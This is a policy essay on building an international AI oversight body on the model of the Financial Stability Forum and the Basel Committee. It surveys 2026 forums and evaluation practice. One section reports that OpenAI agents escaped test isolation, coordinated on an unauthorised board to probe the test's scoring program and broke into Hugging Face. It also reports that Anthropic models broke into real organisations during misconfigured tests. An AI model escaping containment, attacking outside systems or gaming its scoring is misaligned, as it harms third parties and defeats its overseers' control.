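An old institution can also be very slow to change. In December 2010 the IMF's members agreed to give emerging economies a larger share of its votes. The reform took effect only in January 2016, because it needed ratification and the US Congress withheld its approval for five years.

The Financial Stability Forum therefore seems to have contributed less to the speed than the clubs above it did. A club of ministers or leaders that already meets can found a new body within months if its most powerful member agrees and no parliament has to ratify the result. A predecessor mostly saves time afterwards, when the new body needs staff, methods and officials who know each other. Clubs of ministers and leaders already exist for AI, since the G7 and the G20 both discuss it.

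### AI forums that governments could enlarge

The network of AI safety institutes is the closest thing AI has to the Financial Stability Forum. It began in November 2024 with ten members, which have not changed since: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and dropped the word "safety" from its name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network has a coordinator instead of a chair, and Britain took on that role at the same meeting.

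The network finished its first guidance document around the time of its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the contents. The guidance is for evaluators who test models built by other organisations. It explains how to decide what a test should measure, make results comparable and get a model to perform as well as it can, and what records to keep. Individual institutes have also published advice. Canada's, for example, argued that evaluators should be as open as possible about their methods but withhold details that might help someone build a weapon.

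The network works carefully and slowly. After San Diego, AISI reported a consensus that evaluators should test whole AI systems, not just the models inside them, but no agreement yet on how to do so.

China, India and Brazil are not members of the network. The institutes generally lack regulatory power, with the main exception being the European Union, whose AI Office can enforce the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models. The American member is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets measurement standards. NIST (2026) said that this institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, much as bank supervisors defend national interests in Basel.

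The G7 started the Hiroshima process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The process has since spread well beyond the G7, with 69 countries and the EU in its group of friends and 52 companies and organisations among its supporting partners (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). China and India are outside the G7 and had no part in writing the code. Developers can also choose whether to report on how they follow it.

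The OECD has a permanent staff, which would be useful to a new board. In July 2024 it merged its AI work with the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group founded in 2020. The combined partnership had 44 members at the time, including India and Brazil but not China. It can collect evidence and make recommendations, but it cannot impose requirements on companies. The OECD's influence has come through other forums. It adopted principles for AI in May 2019, and a month later the G20, which includes China, based its own principles on them.

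China and the United States both signed the declaration of the first AI summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted the next ones, and Geneva is to follow in 2027. Almost any government can attend these summits, but they lack continuity. Each host rewrites the agenda, no secretariat carries the work over, and in Paris the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

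The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum. It has set up a scientific panel of 40 researchers, which published its first assessment on 1 July 2026, and a Global Dialogue on AI, which met in Geneva the following week. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the non-profit Partnership on AI, wants to link both with the network of institutes. She argued in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026) that this would let more of the world help decide what evaluators measure and how.

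An article that the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, published later that month went further, arguing that AI governance already has enough organisations but lacks ways for them to cooperate. It recommended common formats for reporting incidents, shared test methods and regional networks, all of which could start without a political agreement. These steps would be inexpensive and uncontroversial. But two problems came up within weeks. A common format for incident reports is useful only to governments that receive the reports, and the institutes can't test a model that a developer keeps from them.

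### The break-ins of summer 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated while it tested their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

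At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth case in September, according to Reuters.

These failures were serious and crossed borders as easily as a bank failure does, but the known damage was much smaller. It fell on a few organisations, and no finance minister had to rescue anyone. 2026 is a fair test of how governments respond to a warning, but not of how they would respond to an AI disaster on the scale of Lehman's collapse.

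### What governments founded by December

A White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to establish any new body for AI oversight, Stan (2026) reported on 1 September in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. *G20 ministers agree on six-part framework for emerging technology* (2026) reported that the G20's technology ministers met in North Carolina that week and adopted a consensus statement on AI, research, intellectual property, workforce training and supply chains. Carney and Solomon suggested their technology stability board later that month. By then, Solomon had discussed incidents like the attack on Hugging Face with Altman and with his counterparts in other countries, and Narcity reported that the president of the European Commission had promised to work with Canada and others on model evaluation and early warnings.

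Meanwhile Britain, the network's coordinator, was losing access to the models it was supposed to test. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting AISI examine it first. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had received the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so at first this looked like one company's choice.

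On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI released more models. ITPro, citing Politico, reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to give AISI access to them until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official defended this as the policy for every new frontier model because the companies were American.

The Trump administration gave way in October. On the 12th, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would again get the most powerful models before release. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, he credited a meeting of ministers and technology executives that King Charles hosted. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* adds that the institute was already evaluating Google's Gemini 4 Argon and has access through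 voluntary agreements with developers. Asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

In Narayan's account, the network plays no part in solving the problem, though both governments belong to it. The Financial Stability Forum did not have this weakness in 2008. American banks did a great deal of business in London, where British supervisors could legally demand information from them. AISI had only an invitation, which another member could withdraw for several weeks.

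The American position on domestic rules moved a little at the same time. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). Four days later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models with hacking abilities and keep a registry of serious incidents, according to Report.az's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). A few days before the scientists' request, Henna Virkkunen, who oversees technology at the European Commission, had said that the EU's own AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

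Finance ministers were among the first to agree on something practical. In October the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors approved joint exercises to simulate AI-driven cyberattacks, after which they will revise their emergency manuals. Their deputies had already been discussing the idea, according to The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*, and the ministers approved it in Bangkok, where they were already meeting for the IMF's annual meeting. This is good evidence that existing forums are useful, at least when the officials attending run the institutions that have to act.

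The G7's digital ministers were less decisive when they met online on 20 October. Their chair's statement mentioned the option of a dedicated high-level group on frontier models, which would connect four existing G7 groups: one for digital policy, one for cybersecurity agencies, one for cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks, and one under the foreign ministries. The ministers did not create the group, and the statement recommended using work already under way, including that of the network of institutes, the OECD and the Hiroshima process. 春夏冬 points out that this suits Japan, which already runs a framework it can contribute, whereas a new organisation would reopen the contest over who designs and leads it. Existing forums can therefore delay the creation of a new organisation as well as speed it up, because the governments that run them could lose influence.

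Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October. Their institutes are to share information about frontier risks and consider staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). In December, King Charles launched AI principles with executives from the largest developers. Under the principles, developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that they aren't designed to shape future regulation.

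By 4 December, 141 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, governments had not founded a new international body for AI. Within 141 days of Lehman's collapse, the G20's leaders had held a summit and told the Financial Stability Forum to expand its membership. Forums existed beforehand in both cases. In 2026 the losses were small and the United States opposed a new body, so the comparison suggests that the size of the losses and the US position matter more than having a forum ready, but it can't show which of the two matters more.

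Andy Burnham told MPs that an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions appeared to have used AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said Britain's cybersecurity centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" under Britain's presidency in 2027. It would commit governments to keeping people in control of AI, requiring developers to disclose risks and incidents, letting independent experts assess the companies, and making sure the public benefits.

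The G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026 has little room for such a plan. The United States has cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, and AI appears in them mainly as a field for innovation. HuffPost Greece's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20* reports that the United States has also not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank. The heads of both institutions attended the Washington summit in 2008.

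Britain also held the presidency in 2009, when the leaders created the FSB in London, but now it would be short of time and possibly opposed by Washington. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico, describes disagreements within the effort and a very tight timetable. The Manchester summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, more than 16 months after the attack on Hugging Face. Even if the leaders agree there, the compact Burnham has described is a set of commitments, and someone would still have to found a body to check them.

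## The leaders' club and who belongs to it

A leaders' club is a small, self-selected group of heads of government that gives political direction without a treaty. It becomes useful when a problem is bigger than any one regulator's job. AI is such a problem, because technology, trade, defence and finance ministries each control part of the response. Regulators can agree on a great deal without their heads of government, as the Basel Committee did when it wrote two full sets of bank capital rules, in 1988 and 2004, before the G20's leaders first met.

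### What leaders add to a network of regulators

A regulator can promise only what its own law allows. Leaders can assign a task to several ministries and agencies at once, including reluctant ones. They can also make trades that officials can't, because a bank supervisor has little to offer a foreign colleague who dislikes a capital rule, while a president can make a concession on something else. Summits also work as deadlines, since no government wants to arrive with nothing to announce. And once a prime minister has publicly endorsed a rule, the supervisor who has to impose it can cite that endorsement when banks complain.

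At the St Petersburg summit in September 2013, the G20 leaders told the FSB to develop proposals by the end of 2014 on how much loss-absorbing capacity the largest banks should have. This is money that a bank has raised from investors who lose it if the bank fails, so that taxpayers don't have to step in as they did in 2008. The FSB, which Carney then chaired, published a draft in November 2014, days before the Brisbane summit, and the final standard in November 2015, a week before the leaders endorsed it in Antalya.

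The standard covered 30 banks in 11 countries. They needed loss-absorbing capacity of at least 16% of their risk-weighted assets from January 2019 and at least 18% from January 2022. Banks from emerging economies, which in 2015 meant four Chinese banks, had six more years to meet each requirement. China had belonged to the FSB from the start, and it probably agreed to the standard in return for the delay.

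After that, the FSB reported to the G20 every year on members' progress. The standard faced a hard test in March 2023, when Credit Suisse, one of the 30 banks, was close to failure. It had issued plenty of bonds for this situation. The Swiss government nevertheless arranged a sale to UBS with public guarantees and spared those bondholders, although it wiped out a riskier kind of debt. The leaders' deadline had produced a common standard in just over two years, but it did not ensure that governments would rely on it in a panic.

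### Four places an AI mandate could come from

| Forum | Members | United States and China | How it decides | Who does the follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven rich democracies, with the EU taking part | United States only | Consensus | Ministers and officials, under a presidency that changes every year |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Both | Consensus | The FSB in finance, no equivalent in AI |
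| US–China talks | Two countries | Both | Both must agree | Officials on each side |
| United Nations | 193 countries | Both | Votes in the General Assembly; in the Security Council, five countries including both powers have a veto | A permanent secretariat and specialised agencies |

The G7 can move quickly because it is small and its members are mostly allies. The G20 includes both AI powers, but either can block its decisions. Two countries negotiating alone can reach agreements that no larger group could, though other countries have no say. The UN can speak for nearly every country but has the hardest time reaching a decision. All four kinds of group dealt with AI in 2026.

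### The G7 at Évian

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the G7's leaders at Évian from 15 to 17 June, days after American export controls had forced Anthropic to switch off its newest models. According to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026), Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the danger of such models, but he called their response "strictly nationalist". In Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, he also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that someone could shut it off at any moment. France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down.

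The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models, partly to build defences against cyberattacks by rivals such as China. Macron expected progress within weeks. Britain, a G7 member, still lost early access to new models in September.

Évian did produce something like the mandate of 2013. In a joint statement, the leaders said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. By October, when the G7's finance ministers approved their cyberattack exercises, officials with real powers were working on part of that task, whether or not the request from Évian was the reason. But the task concerned AI's effects on the economy. It did not cover how companies build and release models, an issue on which the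 other leaders would have had to confront Washington.

The G7 would also be an awkward place to start a body that China is meant to join later. Macron said that democratic countries ultimately want to keep authoritarian governments from getting advanced AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, told the leaders that the G7 should produce both the most capable and the second most capable AI. He thought the lunch ended with a consensus that "we need something". Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea took part in some of the discussions, but only as guests.

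France made another attempt in November. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opens by reaffirming a shared interest in, and common responsibility for, building AI that is safe, secure and widely available.

### The G20 under an American presidency

Solomon convened the G20's ministers himself in September because the United States holds the presidency and sets the official agenda. Four days after the meeting, he told reporters that Canada was working with its partners "to see where this lands", Narcity reports.

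The leaders will meet in December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami that belongs to the president's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). The State Department named economic growth and security as the summit's subjects in a post, according to 1news.az's *U.S. State Department names topics of G20 leaders' summit in Miami*. AI is the third of three themes, after deregulation and energy. A working group on innovation covers AI, other new technologies and workforce skills.

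The American agenda for Miami includes some international coordination, and NDTV Profit describes one of its aims as preventing fragmented national rules from holding back commercial innovation. The International Chamber of Commerce has warned that differing national AI standards are already raising companies' costs. A stability board would also try to bring national rules closer together, but its purpose would be to ensure that every country had adequate ones. The American agenda is more likely to produce an agreement to limit regulation. The finance ministers of the G20, which created the FSB, are also reviewing the rules that governments wrote after 2008 and looking for parts to undo.

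Other members want different things from the summit. The EU has the strictest rules, and developing countries want affordable access to chips, data centres and cloud computing. India, according to NDTV Profit, will look for a middle path and argue for open-source systems. Given the quarrels over Ukraine, trade and South Africa's exclusion, the leaders may struggle to agree on any joint declaration. They could adopt one over a single member's objection, as they did in Johannesburg in November 2025, when the United States boycotted the summit and objected to the text. But an AI mandate adopted that way would achieve little without the United States, because most of the leading developers are based there.

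Trump told reporters that he expects 14 or 15 countries from outside the G20 to attend the Miami summit and that he does not expect President Putin (dpa-AFX, *Trump rechnet nicht mit Putin bei G20-Gipfel*, 2026). A meeting on the sidelines may matter more for AI. In July, *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reported that sources saw Miami as a setting for Trump and Xi to meet after the United States had hollowed out the G20's agenda.

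### The United States and China on their own

Before Miami, Trump and Xi had met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. In Washington, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for telling each other about incidents.

The United States and China used different names for their AI dialogue and incident channel. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which otherwise say almost the same thing. "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, though in most writing on AI it means systems far more capable than people.

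The channel could be useful in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. The researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if AI agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered the attack. But the details are still open. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the agreement defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. A stolen model, an intrusion carried out with AI and a market crash might all count as incidents.

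Before the Shenzhen meeting, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. This promise is wider than the 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much easier to forget because neither government put it in a written statement. The White House published the 2024 understanding.

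The Chinese account of the meeting is more general. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the state-run Global Times reports that Xi asked both countries to communicate better about AI's safety risks and to keep AI under human control. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries had objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him room to approve talks, but that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

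Two governments can therefore talk while they compete. This is an advantage over the G20, where the same quarrel could hold up everyone's business. But the talks depend heavily on two men who get on well, and no third country can rely on what they say to each other.

### The United Nations in September

Almost two-thirds of the leaders who spoke at the UN General Assembly raised AI, according to an internal UN report cited by Regroup Playbook. Their proposals differed widely. Britain wanted global principles, Turkey a UN convention and Austria an agreement on autonomous weapons, while Germany and Singapore asked for mandatory testing and incident reporting.

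The Finnish and Norwegian plan gathered the most support. On 22 September, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Ireland, South Africa and Turkey, issued a joint statement (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). In it, they asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call governments together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. By November more than 30 countries had backed the plan, which commits them only to exploring the idea.

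Altman and Amodei both spoke when the Security Council discussed AI the next day. Ramos complained in IPS Journal that, apart from the representatives of member countries, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was the only speaker from outside the industry. The discussion left out jobs and inequality because the Council's mandate is peace and security. Several members warned the Council not to get in the way of UN agencies that already work on AI. Michael Kratsios told the Council that nobody can govern a technology they do not understand. Ramos thinks a well-staffed body would meet that objection.

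Chatham House, a British think tank, says that none of these forums, including the UN, the G20 and the OECD, has made substantial progress on governing AI. It attributes the UN's lack of progress to spending cuts, a lack of technical expertise and the search for consensus, which weakens texts to what the least willing member will accept. Chatham House expects durable rules to appear only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly worse than cooperating. The FSB's history supports this view, although the Basel rules of 1988 show that regulators can sometimes act without a crash on the scale of 2008.

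### Why Washington and Beijing go their own way

Trump's objection is the most immediate obstacle. In Shenzhen he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called the technology almost completely good, but said it had some bad elements and that "we have to watch it". His government has talked to China, signed an agreement with companies and let Britain test American models, but it rejects a body that would give other governments a say over American developers.

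Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the Associated Press reported. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An international board could make some use of the audits if it could see them, but the accord gives foreign regulators no role and does not cover Chinese developers. It also relies on companies to police themselves, as governments let banks do before 2008.

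China has meanwhile started its own club, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It began in July, around the time of a large AI conference in Shanghai that Xi opened. Görgen (2026), in *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI*, counted 29 countries at the launch, including China. In August, Ramos put the membership at 38 in the Argentine newspaper Perfil. Some countries may have joined in between, or the two may have counted differently.

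Ramos describes WAICO's aim as narrowing the AI gap by helping developing countries innovate and use the technology. It also covers infrastructure investment and technology transfer. All its founding members take part in the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China has put about $1.5 trillion into construction contracts and investments in partner countries since 2013. She believes China wants to write the AI rules for everyone else, and compares WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China also led others in founding. Citing Reuters, she adds that the US State Department was preparing a letter urging countries in American-led AI groups to choose a side.

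WAICO's offer makes it harder to persuade governments to join a safety board. A government that wants data centres and cheap models can see what it would get from WAICO, whereas a safety board would mostly ask it to adopt rules. A country could belong to both, as many belong to both the World Bank and the Chinese-led infrastructure bank, but pressure to choose would make that difficult.

The third obstacle is that most frontier AI development takes place in two countries. American organisations produced 59 notable AI models and Chinese organisations 35, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, cited by Ramos. Private investment in 2025 reached $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China. The private figure understates Chinese investment, since Chatham House gives a forecast of $98 billion for all Chinese AI investment that year. In 2013, the leaders needed 11 governments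 to cover the 30 most important banks, and each of those governments needed the others. In AI, an agreement between the United States and China could cover most frontier development, while all other governments together could cover little of it.

Chatham House argues that this gives neither the United States nor China a reason to accept limits. The United States can regulate its companies at home if it wants to, and China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training. This argument is stronger against a treaty with inspectors than against a body like the FSB, whose members apply common standards through their own officials. Chatham House also assumes that each government can protect itself by regulating at home. The summer's break-ins suggest otherwise, since a badly contained model in one country can attack systems in another.

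### The people outside the room

Ramos objects to countries having to accept rules already written by others. The Global Partnership on AI now has 46 members and is supposed to be open to anyone, but countries must endorse the OECD's AI principles to join, even if they had no say in them. She knows the process she is criticising well, having presented those principles to the G20 herself in 2019.

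Görgen is more worried about who bears the economic harm. AI could displace workers everywhere, and he expects it to hit hardest in economies that export the services AI agents are learning to perform. Poorer countries would supply data, energy, minerals and customers, while the profits went to a few companies in two countries. If only Washington and its allies create the institutions, he writes, they will manage the change for their own members and "leave everyone else managing the consequences". His objection is partly about the issues such institutions would cover. A board that dealt only with dangerous frontier models would do nothing about lost jobs in Manila or Nairobi, even if the Philippines and Kenya had seats.

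The usual reply is that a small group can act first and admit others later. The FATF began with 16 members, and more than 200 jurisdictions have since committed to its standards. Trager's plan relies on the same idea. A body that waited for everyone might still be discussing membership when the next serious incident happened, and countries with no AI industry would suffer from the incident as much as anyone.

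That reply is good on speed but weaker on fairness. Most of the countries that now follow the FATF's rules had no part in writing the first version, and those that fall short can end up on its lists. By contrast, the Financial Stability Forum admitted the large emerging economies before governments wrote most of the post-crisis rules. China therefore had a seat when the FSB settled the timetable for loss-absorbing capacity, and its banks got six more years. If it had joined afterwards, it would have faced the choice Ramos describes, to endorse the text or stay out.

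An AI body could start with a few governments and avoid this if it admitted others before adopting its first binding deadlines, or promised to reopen its standards when they joined. Either would slow it down somewhat. Regional groups like the FSB's, which give outsiders a voice but no part in decisions, are a faster compromise. They would probably not satisfy India or Brazil, which have been full members of the FSB since 2009, and WAICO's members would have little reason to prefer them to WAICO.

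## Setting technical standards without a treaty

China's seat at the FSB mattered because governments gain or lose a lot from the details of a standard, such as its deadlines. Leaders leave most of those details to standard-setting bodies. The Basel Committee's rule on bank capital is the usual example of this approach working well.

### How a bank capital standard is made

A bank pays for its loans partly with borrowed money, such as deposits, and partly with its shareholders' money, called common equity. When loans go bad, the shareholders lose first, so a bank with more common equity can lose more before its depositors are in danger. Until 2010 the international minimum was only 2% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which regulators count safer assets at less than their full value.

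The supervisors on the Basel Committee drafted a stricter rule and published it for public comment in December 2009. Banks and their trade associations commented at length over the next four months. The committee normally allows 90 days for comments.

Meanwhile national supervisors used confidential data from 263 banks in 23 jurisdictions to work out how each would have fared under the draft. The largest banks' average ratio would have fallen from 11.1% to 5.7% under the new deductions and risk weights. To reach 7%, they would have needed another €577 billion in common equity, against combined profits of €209 billion in 2009. This shortfall is a large part of why the committee gave them so long to comply.

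The central bank governors and heads of supervision who oversee the Basel Committee agreed on the capital requirements in September 2010, and G20 leaders endorsed them in Seoul that November. The European Union and the United States wrote them into law in 2013. Under the committee's timetable, the minimum rose to 4.5% by January 2015, and a 2.5% buffer followed in four yearly steps ending in January 2019. Full application therefore took more than eight years from the agreement, even where governments kept to the schedule.

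The table shows how the rule applies to an invented bank, using the standard risk weights of the time.

| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 650 | 100% | 650 |
| Mortgages | 1,000 | 35% | 350 |
| Its own government's bonds | 500 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 2,150 | | 1,000 |

The minimum is 4.5% of 1,000, or 45, and the buffer is 2.5%, or 25, so the bank must have 70 in common equity. That is 3.3% of its total assets, so the requirement depends heavily on the weights. If losses reduce its equity to 60, it can stay open, but it has to keep at least 60% of its profits instead of paying them out in dividends and bonuses. If its equity falls below the minimum of 45, its supervisor can step in.

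### Legal powers and access to firms

The officials who wrote this rule could enforce it at home. A bank supervisor can block a dividend, order a bank to raise equity and ultimately help to close it. It also has a legal right to see the bank's books and a duty to keep them secret. The impact study depended on both, since few banks would volunteer figures showing they would fail a test if their competitors might see them.

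Most AI safety institutes, unlike the EU's AI Office, have no such powers. The EU's code of practice, from July 2025, is also the closest text to a Basel rule for frontier models. Thirteen independent experts drafted it in under a year, with comments from about 1,000 participants. Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta refused to sign it, but the act still applies to Meta's models in Europe. This is roughly how a bank standard works once it becomes law, although only one jurisdiction wrote this code.

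Developers decide who sees an unreleased model unless their own government decides for them, as Britain's AISI found in September 2026. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Washington at one point restricted Anthropic's Mythos model to American nationals. Under such a rule, a foreign supervisor could not test the model even if the developer wanted it to.

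An AI version of the impact study would need every large developer to run a draft test on its newest models and share the results confidentially, including unfavorable ones. A stability board could ask developers to do this, but few of its members outside the EU could require them to comply.

### A common way of measuring

Basel's percentages also rely on accounting. Banks publish audited accounts, and "a loan of 100" means much the same thing in Tokyo as in Frankfurt. But American and European banks follow different accounting rules, which treat derivatives so differently that the same bank can look much smaller under the American rules. The committee deals with this by adding its own definitions, which it could do because the accounts were already fairly reliable.

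The AI safety institutes have been trying to create something similar through joint testing. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial on Llama 3.1, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. They tested its general knowledge, its ability to answer from a supplied text without inventing things, and its skill in several languages. The most useful finding was that small differences in testing method changed the results.

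The network's next exercise tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and people still had to check the software that graded the answers. In July 2025 the institutes published tests of AI agents covering leaks of private data, fraud and hacking. Scores in the hacking tests depended partly on settings such as the number of attempts allowed.

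Such settings can change a score greatly. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 hacking tasks on any one attempt. An institute that allows one attempt per task will see it solve about 10 tasks. If another institute allows ten independent attempts per task, the agent's chance of solving each task at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, so that institute will see it solve about 65. Both measurements are correct, but a rule that banned agents scoring above 50 would ban this agent in one country and allow it in the other.

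The American and British institutes have gone furthest in testing models before public release. In late 2024 they ran separate, complementary tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 and published joint reports. They found that testers could usually get around Claude's built-in safeguards. But the project involved only two governments, its developers and testers already knew each other, and it depended on the companies' consent. The network's first two joint exercises used models with public weights, so they did not show whether ten institutes could share confidential access.

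The network's July 2026 guidance is probably the right place to start, because it tries to make results comparable before anyone sets a limit. The members have no equivalent of the 7%, which would be an agreed score above which a developer may not release a model. The example above suggests that they could not set a meaningful limit until they had agreed on the settings.

### Time to practise

The Basel Committee also began without a numerical standard, and it took 14 years to reach its first capital standard in 1988. A deal between two of its members finally produced agreement. In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a joint proposal on capital, and other countries had to consider what would happen to their banks in London and New York if they stayed out. The institutes' joint reports of 2024 could have started something similar, but Washington's later restrictions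 on British access make that look less promising.

The bigger difference is that frontier models don't last nearly as long as banking products. A mortgage in 2019 was much like a mortgage in 2009, so bank data from the end of 2009 was still a reasonable basis for a rule that took full effect nine years later. Anthropic, by contrast, unveiled Mythos in April 2026 (Euronews, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*, 2026) and launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Even a standard written in one year would apply to models that nobody had tested during the drafting.

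A standard can stay useful as AI models change if it sets a testing procedure instead of a required score. It could require a developer to let outsiders test each new model for hacking ability for a set number of days, and let the testers choose the tasks and change them every few months. Compliance with such a rule is harder to compare across countries, because two governments could both claim to follow it while one of them ran easy tests.

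### Banks' own models and developers' own tests

Expert committees often depend on the industry they regulate for knowledge, and the industry can use that dependence to weaken the rules, a problem known as regulatory capture. The best-known example in banking comes from the Basel Committee. Basel II, its 2004 package of rules, let large banks use their own supervisor-approved models to estimate how risky their loans were.

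Suppose that the bank in the table uses its own model and puts its risk-weighted assets at 600 instead of 1,000. It now needs only 42 in common equity instead of 70, although its loans have not changed. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig found that German banks' models underestimated default rates by between half a percentage point and one point. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach, which suggests they knew that the loans were riskier than the models estimated. In 2013 the Basel Committee compared how large banks rated the same borrowers and found that differences in judgement alone could move an outlier's capital ratio two percentage points above or below a benchmark of 10%.

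AI developers have more control over their tests than banks had over their models. Usually a company chooses the tasks and settings, runs the test, interprets the result and decides whether to release the model. Each step leaves room for the kind of optimism that the German study found. Companies can also run tests badly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the summer's break-ins.

One reply is that only the companies know enough to write the tests. Microsoft made a version of this argument in 2024, when it proposed that industry standards come first, domestic regulation build on them, and international governance build on both, on the grounds that the private sector is pioneering AI. The argument has some merit, but banks made much the same case for their own models before Basel II, and Microsoft would have to follow the rules it wants the industry to help write.

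The stronger reply is that regulators can use a company's tests without relying on them entirely. For trading risk, the Basel Committee compares a bank's model with its actual losses. A bank calculates the loss it should exceed on only 1% of days, which is two or three days in a trading year of 250. If its losses exceed that figure on five days or more, its capital requirement usually rises, and at ten days the supervisor presumes the model is wrong. For loans, the committee agreed in 2017 that a bank's own estimates can't reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the standard figure. The bank in the example would have to use 725 instead of 600, and would need about 51 in common equity.

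Both of these checks are hard to copy for AI. Banks have losses every week, so bad models show up in the data, whereas nobody wants to wait for a biological attack to find out whether a developer's test was too easy. A limit like the 72.5% requires a standard calculation to compare with the company's own, and the institutes do not have one yet. They could more simply rerun a sample of each developer's tests and add tasks the developer has never seen. The EU's code already expects developers to use outside evaluators in many cases. All of this requires access, so the capture problem is hardest to solve in countries whose institutes have the weakest powers.

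### The FSB's guidance on AI in finance

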